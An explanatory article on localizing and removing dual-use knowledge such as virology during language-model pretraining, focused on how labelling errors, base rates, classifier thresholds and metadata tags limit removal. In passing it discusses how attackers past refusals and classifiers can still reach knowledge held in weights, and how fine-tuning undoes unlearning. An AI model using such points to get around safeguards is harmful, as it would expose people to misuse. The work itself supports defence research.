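# How errors in concept labels limit the localization of knowledge during pretraining

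## Background: removable knowledge and the labels it depends on

Knowledge localization is a family of methods for training a language model so that what it learns about a chosen concept, such as virology, ends up in a known part of the network. The developer can later delete that part, which should remove the knowledge. These methods require identifying the training documents that concern the concept. A web corpus holds billions of documents, so software labels most of them, and some of the labels are wrong. The number and kind of these errors affect how completely the developer can remove the knowledge.

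### How a model learns, and where the knowledge goes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. During pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, a training program checks those probabilities against the token that really came next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it: about 0.7 if the model gave it a 50% chance, about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program then computes the gradient, which states for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

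$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The program repeats this update for each batch in the corpus.

The training rule does not tie a subject to particular weights, so a page about coronaviruses adjusts the same weights as a recipe for soup. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) call this usual procedure dense training because all the data update all the parameters.

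Studies of finished models support this, though they disagree on details. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced single facts, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue being German, through two open models of about 8 billion parameters. They looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name before the model could answer correctly. For most facts, the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts also had at least one backup route through other layers. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a more localized result. In seven models, it found single early neurons tied to particular people or places, and suppressing such a neuron made the model lose its facts about that one entity. Both findings can be true, since a neuron may give access to facts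 stored elsewhere. Neither shows a developer where to cut out virology, which consists of thousands of facts and methods and overlaps with ordinary medicine.

### Why a developer might want knowledge in a removable place

Preventing misuse is the most commonly cited reason for making knowledge removable. Knowledge of virology helps researchers make vaccines, but it could also help someone design a pathogen. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on inputs and outputs. Anthropic's post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that an attacker who gets past these safeguards can still reach the knowledge, because it remains in the model's weights. Unlearning, which means further training a finished model to remove the knowledge, tends not to last. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*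 (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning method it tested.

The case for tiered access is that some users have a good reason to want the dangerous material. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. These tiers differ in their safeguards, whereas Roland and colleagues want tiers that differ in knowledge. Training a separate model for each group of users would achieve that, but it would require a full training run per group. A single model with four removable modules gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one run.

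Takedown requests are another reason to remove knowledge from a model. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Courts have split on whether a model contains a copy of a work. A Munich court found in 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of certain song lyrics, and an English court found the opposite for the image generator Stable Diffusion. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their personal data erased. According to *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), experts widely regard retraining from scratch without the data as the most compliant response, but it costs so much that the French regulator accepts cost as a possible ground for refusal.

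"Unlearning" often refers to both takedowns and misuse safeguards, which have different requirements. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates erasing the influence of particular training data from removing a capability for which the developer has only some examples. A takedown request specifies the text to remove. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give the example of a New York Times investigation into corporate pollution. After removal, the model should no longer recall details reported only in that article, but it should keep what it learned about environmental regulation from other sources. A virology safeguard would fail if the model kept the dangerous knowledge it learned from other sources. If fifty documents explain a dangerous technique, the model must not learn it from any of them, and nobody has a list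 of those documents.

### Label, train, ablate, test

The work runs in four steps.

1. Label. The developer decides what counts as the concept and marks the training documents that fall under it, usually with a classifier, sometimes with metadata such as a web address.
2. Train. The marks determine which parameters each document may update. Marked documents mainly update the removable parameters, a small set of weights reserved for the concept. The rest of the corpus trains the shared parameters, which stay in the model.
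3. Ablate. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero or deletes them.
4. Test. The developer measures what remains of the concept, what else the model has lost, and how fast fine-tuning brings the concept back.

The order matters because the labels are used during training. A developer who discovers a batch of unmarked virology papers after training can correct the list, but the model has already learned from those papers, and applying the corrected list from the start requires another pretraining run.

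The standard comparison is data filtering, which leaves the marked documents out of training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) calls it a gold standard of unlearning, since a model cannot retain what it never saw. That description assumes perfect labels, but a real filter uses the same faulty labels as any other method, and every document it misses goes into training as normal text. A fair test therefore compares a method with a perfect filter, to measure how far it falls short of the ideal, and with a filter that uses the same faulty labels, to see whether it improves on filtering in practice.

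If the labels are good enough to steer training, localization may be unnecessary, because a developer could use the same labels to filter the data. Cloud and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with an effect they call absorption. Once labelled examples have specialized the removable parameters in a concept, similar unlabelled text also tends to update mostly those parameters. To the extent that this happens, a missed document does less harm than it would under filtering. Where it does not happen, the remaining advantage of localization is that one run yields several versions of a model, and a developer who needs only the safe version might as well filter.

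### Forget data, retain data and the two label errors

Forget data is the training text that teaches the concept, and retain data is all other text. Both definitions depend on what a document actually teaches, and its label is only a guess about that. Even experts can find a document hard to label. A paper on vaccine manufacture may teach techniques that also serve a weapons maker, and an article filed under medicine may contain a good deal of biology. Roland and colleagues concede that a dangerous capability may be impossible to separate cleanly, by any method, from a useful one it overlaps heavily with. In such cases the developer has to decide what counts as forget data before anyone can count labelling errors.

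The base rate is the share of the whole corpus that is forget data. The miss rate is the share of forget data that the labels fail to mark, and the false alarm rate is the share of retain data that they mark wrongly. Precision looks from the other side: of all the documents with a mark, it is the share that really are forget data. (Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate.) With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

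$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,(1-m)}{b\,(1-m) + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in total. If 0.1% of the documents are forget data, that is 10 million documents, or 10 billion tokens. Suppose also that the labels have a miss rate of 2% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which both seem small.

| Documents | Marked | Not marked | Total |
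|---|---|---|---|
| Forget data | 9.8 million | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Retain data | 9.99 million | 9.98 billion | 9.99 billion |

Half of the documents that the classifier marks as forget documents are wrongly marked, even though its false alarm rate is tiny, because retain documents outnumber forget documents by 999 to 1. At a false alarm rate of 1%, precision would fall to about 9%. To reach 90% precision at the same miss rate, the classifier could wrongly mark only about one retain document in 9,200.

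A false alarm puts useful knowledge where the developer will later delete it or, under filtering, keeps it out of the model. In the table the loss is only 0.1% of the retain data, but it is likely to be concentrated in subjects close to the concept, here perhaps immunology and epidemiology, because those documents look most like virology. The same loss would hardly matter if it were spread evenly. The model also loses less if unmarked documents teach the same things.

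A miss lets the concept into the shared parameters, where ablation cannot remove it. The 200,000 missed documents make up only 0.002% of the corpus, but they contain 200 million tokens, which is still a lot of virology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which about 137 million (3.7%) were biology, fewer than the tokens missed in the invented corpus. Roland and colleagues used only about 40 million tokens of virology for a model of 800 million parameters, and including them clearly changed how well the model predicted virology text. A miss rate therefore has to be multiplied by the amount of forget data to show how much of the concept gets through. All 200 million missed tokens count in full under filtering, while localization reduces the effective number by an amount that depends on absorption.

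Developers can usually adjust how strict the classifier is to get fewer false negatives but more false positives, or the reverse. Catching nearly all of the target can mean discarding a lot of data. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of its target at 44% precision, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

The invented base rate of 0.1% is lower than the rate in most experiments so far. Forget data made up 20% of the children's stories that Cloud and colleagues used for their main unlearning test, and each of the four special domains in the 800-million-parameter experiment by Roland and colleagues came to about 0.25% of the general text. Shilov and colleagues say that their share of nearly 4% is probably higher than a real developer would face. Good precision is harder to achieve for a rarer concept, so experiments with plentiful forget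 data make labelling look easier than it is for rare concepts.

### From domain experts to auxiliary modules

The idea of a language model with removable parts predates the worry about dual-use knowledge. In DEMix (2021), Gururangan and colleagues replaced every feedforward layer (one of the two main kinds of layer in these networks) with eight parallel "experts", one for each domain, such as court opinions or medical papers. A document's origin determined which expert it trained. In their smallest model, disabling a domain's expert raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model retrained without the domain. But they warned that disabling an expert did not guarantee that the domain's influence was gone, because all domains still shared the other layers.

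Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, uses labels to determine which parameters each piece of text can update. Cloud and colleagues reported that it removed knowledge better than filtering when only part of the forget data was labeled. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced selective gradient masking, which changes where gradient routing blocks the gradient, and tested it on Wikipedia with label errors from a real topic classifier.

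In 2026, Ghosal and colleagues gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own pattern of removable neurons within a shared pool. They built on *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which had suggested that topic or domain annotations could extend such a design to whole subjects. The same year, Roland and colleagues added a separate auxiliary module for each dual-use domain and trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. With labels on only half the data, their method removed far more of the target knowledge than filtering did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work by Roland and colleagues, has not applied it to any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

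*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move a pretrained model's hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Gradient masking alone was not enough. After the new experts were deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25%, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the old parameters but does not remove the knowledge already in them.

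## Labelling a web corpus with classifiers

A developer labelling a web corpus has to decide what the concept includes, how much text each label covers, which program assigns the labels, and what confidence threshold to use for marking text. Each choice changes the miss rate, the false alarm rate or both. Most published measurements come from data filtering, but they matter just as much for localization, which can use the same labels.

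### Where the concept ends

Work on hazardous biology often uses WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test, to define what counts as hazardous. Subject experts wrote its questions to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) based a filter on the biology part. The paper's first version (2025) lists six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and a mixed category called "expanding access". The test comes with 24,453 research papers as forget documents and 66,360 general biology papers as retain documents.

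A classifier can learn from a collection like this, but the collection covers only one kind of writing. It has no lectures or forum posts that explain the same methods, though these also belong to the concept.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They had to make some debatable assignments, such as counting virology, anatomy and medical genetics as medicine in their tests. They also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas a developer wants to find text that makes a model better at medicine. Some text may improve a capability without mentioning the subject, and a subject label will miss it.

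In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language describing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content they wanted to catch. A language model applied it to each document. They later suspected that the line between harmful and harmless content was too subtle to capture in a prompt, and that a model learned it better from labelled examples.

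People who label documents also disagree. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences from a training corpus. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement because both kept most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.46.

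Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any classifier can be. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a classifier can match only one of them. If they disagree on 15% of sentences, its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 92.5%. The limit matters more for a rare concept. In the invented corpus, a definition that leaves annotators unsure about one retain document in a thousand produces 10 million doubtful cases, as many as there are forget documents.

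How often annotators agree seems to depend on how the question is worded. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language judged texts from a web corpus. Their kappa was 0.75 on whether a text had features of that language variety, but only 0.19 on whether a model ought to produce such a text. Annotators will probably agree more often about "laboratory methods for modifying viruses" than about "dangerous biology".

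### Document, passage or token

A document label applies to the whole page, even if the page covers several subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article on hydroponic farming that mentions pathogens, E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A model can learn from many such fragments. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

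Suppose that 1% of the retain documents in the invented corpus each contain 50 tokens of virology among their 1,000 tokens. Together they would hold about 5 billion virology tokens, half as many tokens as all the forget documents contain. A document classifier that made no mistakes would still label these documents as retain, because each one is about something else. Labelling them as forget would capture the 5 billion virology tokens, but would also include 95 billion tokens of other text.

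Splitting documents into passages helps a little. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier that can read 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. But a chunk of that size is longer than most web pages, and the classifier can still miss a short passage within it.

Rathi and Radford label individual tokens. In the loss masking version of their method, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The removal version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

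Nobody has a large corpus with a medical label on every token, so one had to be created. The labelling started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject.

1. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another model picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 features.
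2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of those features responded very strongly, at four standard deviations or more above their average.
3. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step turns a mark on "catheter" into a mark on "insert the catheter".

Running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would take far too much compute, so it was used to label only a sample. A much smaller classifier was then trained on 8.2 million tokens from that sample. The classifier combines a model that processes text forwards with one that processes it backwards, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words on either side. Its accuracy was measured on educational web pages by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.894, compared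 with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose text model with 395 million parameters.

Their document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but made a worse filter. The scores are not comparable, because misclassifying a document affects more text than misclassifying a token. To compare the filters, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering caused a smaller loss of biology knowledge.

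The gap grew with scale. An unfiltered model would need only an estimated 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 estimate is probably less precise than it looks. The models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, roughly a 900-fold range of compute, so the estimate seems to extend the baseline curve beyond the trained models.

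A developer with only coarse labels can still use this approach. The token classifier was only slightly worse when each training token was given the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers were also more robust to labels from a weak classifier. When Rathi and Radford trained a stronger classifier on such labels, it outperformed the weak one at the token level but did worse than it at the document level.

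### Keywords, small classifiers and large models

Keyword matching takes very little compute, runs on ordinary processors, and works best when the target has distinctive names. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, notes that keywords and blocked domains can remove specific facts or events, while abstract concepts need a model-based filter. A large language model can apply a complicated definition, but running one over billions of documents is usually too expensive.

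Chen and colleagues compared six methods for finding CBRN content. One counted the names of dangerous substances and similar entities. Another used two language models, one ordinary and one specialized in harmful text, and marked a document if the specialized model predicted it much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the written constitution, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94.

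Chen and colleagues had no real labelled documents for this comparison, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The ranking on these synthetic documents did not match the results on real text. They pretrained models on data filtered by the small classifier alone, and on data filtered by the small classifier together with the prompted Sonnet. The combined filter was meant to reduce performance on CBRN questions but raised it slightly. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, because real conversations included ambiguous cases that the synthetic examples had not covered.

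The small classifier on its own modestly reduced accuracy on the harmful questions, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not drop significantly.

A cascade saves compute by sending only suspicious documents to the more compute-intensive labeller. O'Brien and colleagues began with keywords. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP forget papers and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. The final list of 6,178 terms includes some that are close to the target, like "filoviruses", and broader ones, like "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

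The keyword stage approved 91.58% of the pretraining documents without further review and sent any document with two or more listed terms to ModernBERT-large, which the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 documents. Because the WMDP papers are so uniform, the fine-tuning data also included versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with web pages that Llama had labelled. Building and running the whole cascade took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same project, the main filtering run did not need a large language model.

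A cascade improves precision, but later stages cannot recover forget documents that the first stage missed. If keywords miss 2% of the forget data and the classifier misses 5% of the forget data that reaches it, the combined miss rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The first stage should therefore mark too many documents rather than too few.

### What 44% precision means

Shilov and colleagues cite the filter by O'Brien and colleagues as a classifier with 44% precision and 98% recall. In O'Brien and colleagues' paper, those two figures and the 8% of data discarded are for the keyword list alone, before the ModernBERT stage. The precision and recall were also measured on a test collection in which about 36% of the documents are forget documents, a far larger share than in any web corpus.

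Much of the result is explained by the make-up of that collection, which includes about 7,700 web pages that O'Brien and colleagues took from those the keyword list had already flagged. Llama labelled 1,027 of them as forget documents and 6,637 as harmless. Because the list had flagged all of these pages, every forget document among them counts as a correct detection and every harmless page as a false alarm. The list's precision was 58% without these pages and 44% with them.

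Flagged web pages give a better idea of how the keyword list performs on the web. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama to label about 74,900 of them across their training and test data, and it labelled about 8,500 as forget documents. If the sample is representative and Llama's labels are correct, the keyword list has a precision of about 11% on web text. Their ModernBERT classifier gives a similar figure. At a threshold of 0.5, it left 0.94% of pretraining documents marked, out of the 8.42% that the keywords had flagged. This is weak confirmation because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

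The recall figure is also probably too high. The forget documents in the test are papers from the same collection that supplied the keywords, rewritten versions of such papers, and web pages that the list had already caught. None is a web page that the list overlooked, so the miss rate on the web is unknown and could be well above 2%.

Because precision depends on the base rate, a number from one collection says little about another. Solving the earlier precision formula for the false alarm rate f, with p for precision, gives

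$$f = \frac{b\,(1-m)\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-b)}$$

With a miss rate of 2% and a precision of 44%, the false alarm rate differs widely between collections.

| Collection | Base rate | False alarm rate at 44% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Test collection of O'Brien and colleagues | 36% | 69% |
| English Wikipedia, with biology as the concept | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Invented web corpus | 0.1% | 0.125% |
| The same corpus with a rarer concept | 0.01% | 0.0125% |

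A filter with "44% precision and 98% recall" might wrongly mark 69% of the harmless documents it reads, or only about one in 800, depending on what share of the documents are harmless. A false alarm rate of 1% is far lower than 69%, but in the invented corpus it reduces precision to about 9%.

The false alarm rate also varies between collections, because some harmless documents are easier to mistake for forget documents than others. The keyword list wrongly flagged about half of the harmless documents in the part of the test that came mostly from academic writing. On the web corpus, it flagged 8.42% of all pages, including those it flagged correctly. Web pages about football or cooking rarely contain two virology terms. To learn how a labeller performs on a particular corpus, a developer has to check documents from that corpus, but a random sample will contain very few forget documents if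 the concept is rare. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the invented corpus would contain only about ten.

### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score above which a document is flagged. O'Brien and colleagues preferred false alarms to misses and set ModernBERT's threshold at 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 0.939. Each threshold is meaningful only for its own classifier, because scores from different classifiers have no common scale.

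The choice of filter greatly affected how much text O'Brien and colleagues removed from the annealing data, the 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text at the end of pretraining. Filtering by keywords alone removed 9.36% of the documents. The cascade removed 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5.

Filtering with keywords alone removed more documents than the cascade, but did not clearly reduce the model's knowledge further. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43.0% right. Filtering with keywords throughout training lowered this to 35.4%, and the cascade at 0.0105 lowered it to 35.3%. The average general benchmark score was 55.5% with keywords alone and 57.4% with the cascade. These are small differences between single training runs, but they suggest that many of the extra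 documents the keywords removed added little to the model's knowledge of the tested topics.

Rathi and Radford tested how much label errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random, from forget to retain and the reverse. Even before any flips, the classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels from the autoencoder. If a is its accuracy and r the share of labels flipped, the resulting error rate is

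$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With a = 0.89, flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering lost effectiveness quickly when the first errors appeared and more slowly once errors were common. A developer with good labels therefore gains more from improving them further than a developer with poor labels does.

They also found that a mediocre classifier can give useful results if its threshold is lowered until it marks almost all of the forget data, even though it then marks a lot of retain data as well. A large enough model can learn most of the retained subjects from the remaining text. In their experiments, this moved models towards the desired combination of poor medical and good general knowledge as scale increased, although the strictest filters also made models worse at everything. The approach needs plenty of spare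 data, so it would be a bad fit for a subject like immunology, where false alarms could remove most of the available text.

Raising the threshold does not always improve precision either, because a classifier can give its highest scores to pages it mislabels. Deas and colleagues used an existing classifier, fitted to Twitter posts, to find African American Language in web text. Human annotators confirmed features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 23.0% of those scoring above 0.9. Many of the wrongly marked texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

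Localization, unlike filtering, does not require a yes or no for every document. Shilov and colleagues in effect use two thresholds, dividing the corpus into text that the classifier confidently marks as forget data, text it confidently marks as retain data, and an unlabelled remainder. The unlabelled documents can update any of the model's parameters, and the method relies on absorption to localize what the model learns from any forget data among them. Roland and colleagues likewise let unlabelled text update all parameters, and note that developers rarely have labels for every document in a real corpus.

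### Errors that follow dialect, community and genre

A miss rate or false alarm rate is an average over the whole corpus, so the rate for certain kinds of text can be much higher. The best-known early evidence comes from a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a widely used web corpus whose creators had removed every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. As Deas and colleagues recount, Dodge and colleagues found that this filter disproportionately removed African American Language. According to Stranisci and colleagues, it also removed harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. Later papers often cite Welbl and colleagues (2021) alongside this work. Shilov and colleagues cite them for high false alarm rates and for missed content recognizable only from context, and *Deep Ignorance* cites them for cultural bias.

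Deas and colleagues report that the C4 list removed about 8% of all documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million. But it removed 37% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604. The classifier was often wrong, so the exact percentage is doubtful, but the gap is large.

Newer filters have the same tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the variety they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Most filters also favoured transcripts of natural speech over song lyrics and social media posts, but the web has few such transcripts.

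Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters, including the C4 word list, on sentences from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training corpora. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier called Dolma flagged 8.1%. A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, because it did not contain the relevant words. The direction and size of the bias therefore depend on the filter.

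In the 500 sentences they reviewed, the two students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This probably overstates the usual error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters also missed a lot. Among the sentences that none of them flagged, a separate safety model marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, the kind of content that three of the four filters target.

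These audits concern toxicity and quality. A virology classifier may have no particular problem with dialect, but it makes other errors. O'Brien and colleagues looked through the documents that their cascade had removed and found that COVID-19 was a common source of false alarms. The removed text included a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Most of the removed documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false alarms too, including a question about how to protect software from reverse engineering.

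The classifier also wrongly removed a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect happened because it had learned only from English text. They did not measure misses in other languages. Their list consists of English technical terms, so a Russian or Chinese text on virology might contain too few of them to reach the classifier.

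## Using URLs and other metadata as labels

Most web corpora keep each page's URL, which identifies the site and sometimes the subject, so it can label the page without a classifier. Much of the evidence on the usefulness of such metadata comes from metadata conditioning, which puts each document's metadata before its text in the model's input. This method does not make knowledge removable, but a newer design does by using each document's source to choose which neurons are updated on it.

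### Tags placed before the text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced metadata conditioning as a way to steer a language model. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a "control code" before each passage, such as the name of a website or a Reddit community. Their model predicts each token from the code c as well as the text so far:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c)$$

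After training, the model continued the opening words "A knife" as a horror story under one code and as a product review under another. For some web pages the code was the full URL, and users could invent new URLs to suggest a subject or a date.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used the idea to make pretraining more efficient. Its method, MeCo, puts a tag such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training. The loss counts only the document's tokens, so the model does not learn to predict the tags. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model also works on prompts without tags.

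Without that final phase, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with tags throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard benchmarks, whose prompts had no tags, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. The plain final phase raised the average to 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, while MeCo needed 160 billion, a third less.

To find out what made the tags useful, Gao and colleagues tried other kinds. Tags that kept only the ending of the site name, such as "org", scored 56.2. Replacing each site name with a random string scored 56.7, the same as the real names, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents rather than from the meaning of the names. Short topics written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", scored 56.6, and writing them took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining took. Each score comes from a single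 training run, so a difference of 0.1 means little.

A few months later, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) got a different result in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages and found that only URLs sped up training. With full URLs as tags, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no clear difference to training speed, although topic labels helped to steer what the finished model wrote. MeCo did no better than ordinary training in their tests, and they suggest that differences in data, models and evaluation software may explain why.

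Gao and colleagues had a language model write topic labels without a preset list, whereas the labels in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* came from 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared coarse and fine versions of the same kinds of label.

| Tag before the text | Possible values | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
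| Full address | Nearly one per page | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, in tenths | About 25 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free text | Unlimited | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every page | 1 | 47.1 |

Models trained with fine quality scores or URLs matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, and models trained with free-text topics matched it after 80 billion. Topics therefore help if they are specific enough, which largely settles the disagreement over them. The coarse quality scores came from the same scoring program as the fine ones, so rounding alone removed the benefit. A developer who stores only a yes or no for each document may be discarding useful information in the same way.

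The blank tokens carry no information about the page, yet they produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for full addresses. Part of the improvement therefore comes from something other than the information in the label.

Conditioning also seems to tolerate many wrong tags. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) used a small language model to tag each page by source, content type and how long its information would stay valid. Training with these tags reached a given level of performance about 30% faster. On 1,000 pages, the tags agreed with those of much stronger models only 75.5% to 82.6% of the time, depending on the category. A tagger with 110 million parameters worked about as well. At least one large open model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was already pretrained on text preceded by tags for content type, language, domain and source.

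A wrong tag in conditioning only makes some text slightly harder to predict, which barely changes benchmark averages. Removal may be less tolerant of labeling errors, because a missed document can do real harm.

### Why short prompts can suffer

The benefit of training with URLs in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* also depended on the prompt. With five worked examples before each question, the model trained with URLs scored 47.8, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7, respectively.

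Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial text whose metadata they knew exactly. They generated the text with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Each sequence began as a single symbol and went through five rounds of replacement. Each round used one of two sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata listed the set used in each round.

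The researchers listed none, one, three or all five of these choices before half of each model's training sequences, and put only blank tags before the other half. They then gave each model the start of a sequence, without metadata, and checked whether its continuation followed the rules.

| Symbols in the prompt | No metadata in training | 1 choice | 3 choices | 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
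| 5 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed metadata failed almost completely on the shortest prompts and recovered on longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover the metadata from the models' internal activity. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five choices, but most of the gap had closed after 50 to 100 symbols. A likely reason is that a model learns less about inferring the grammar from the first few symbols when its tag already gives the answer.

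All the models had about the same average loss on text without metadata, so the failure did not show up in that measure. Real web text is much messier than these grammars, but the pattern fits the result with and without worked examples.

### A tag leaves every parameter open to update

For a developer who wants to remove a concept, these experiments are evidence about labels and not a method of removal. A tag is part of the input. The gradient for a tagged document is

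$$\nabla_\theta\left[-\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c)\right]$$

and θ still stands for all the parameters. A "virology" tag would change what the model reads before a virology paper, but the paper could still update any weight.

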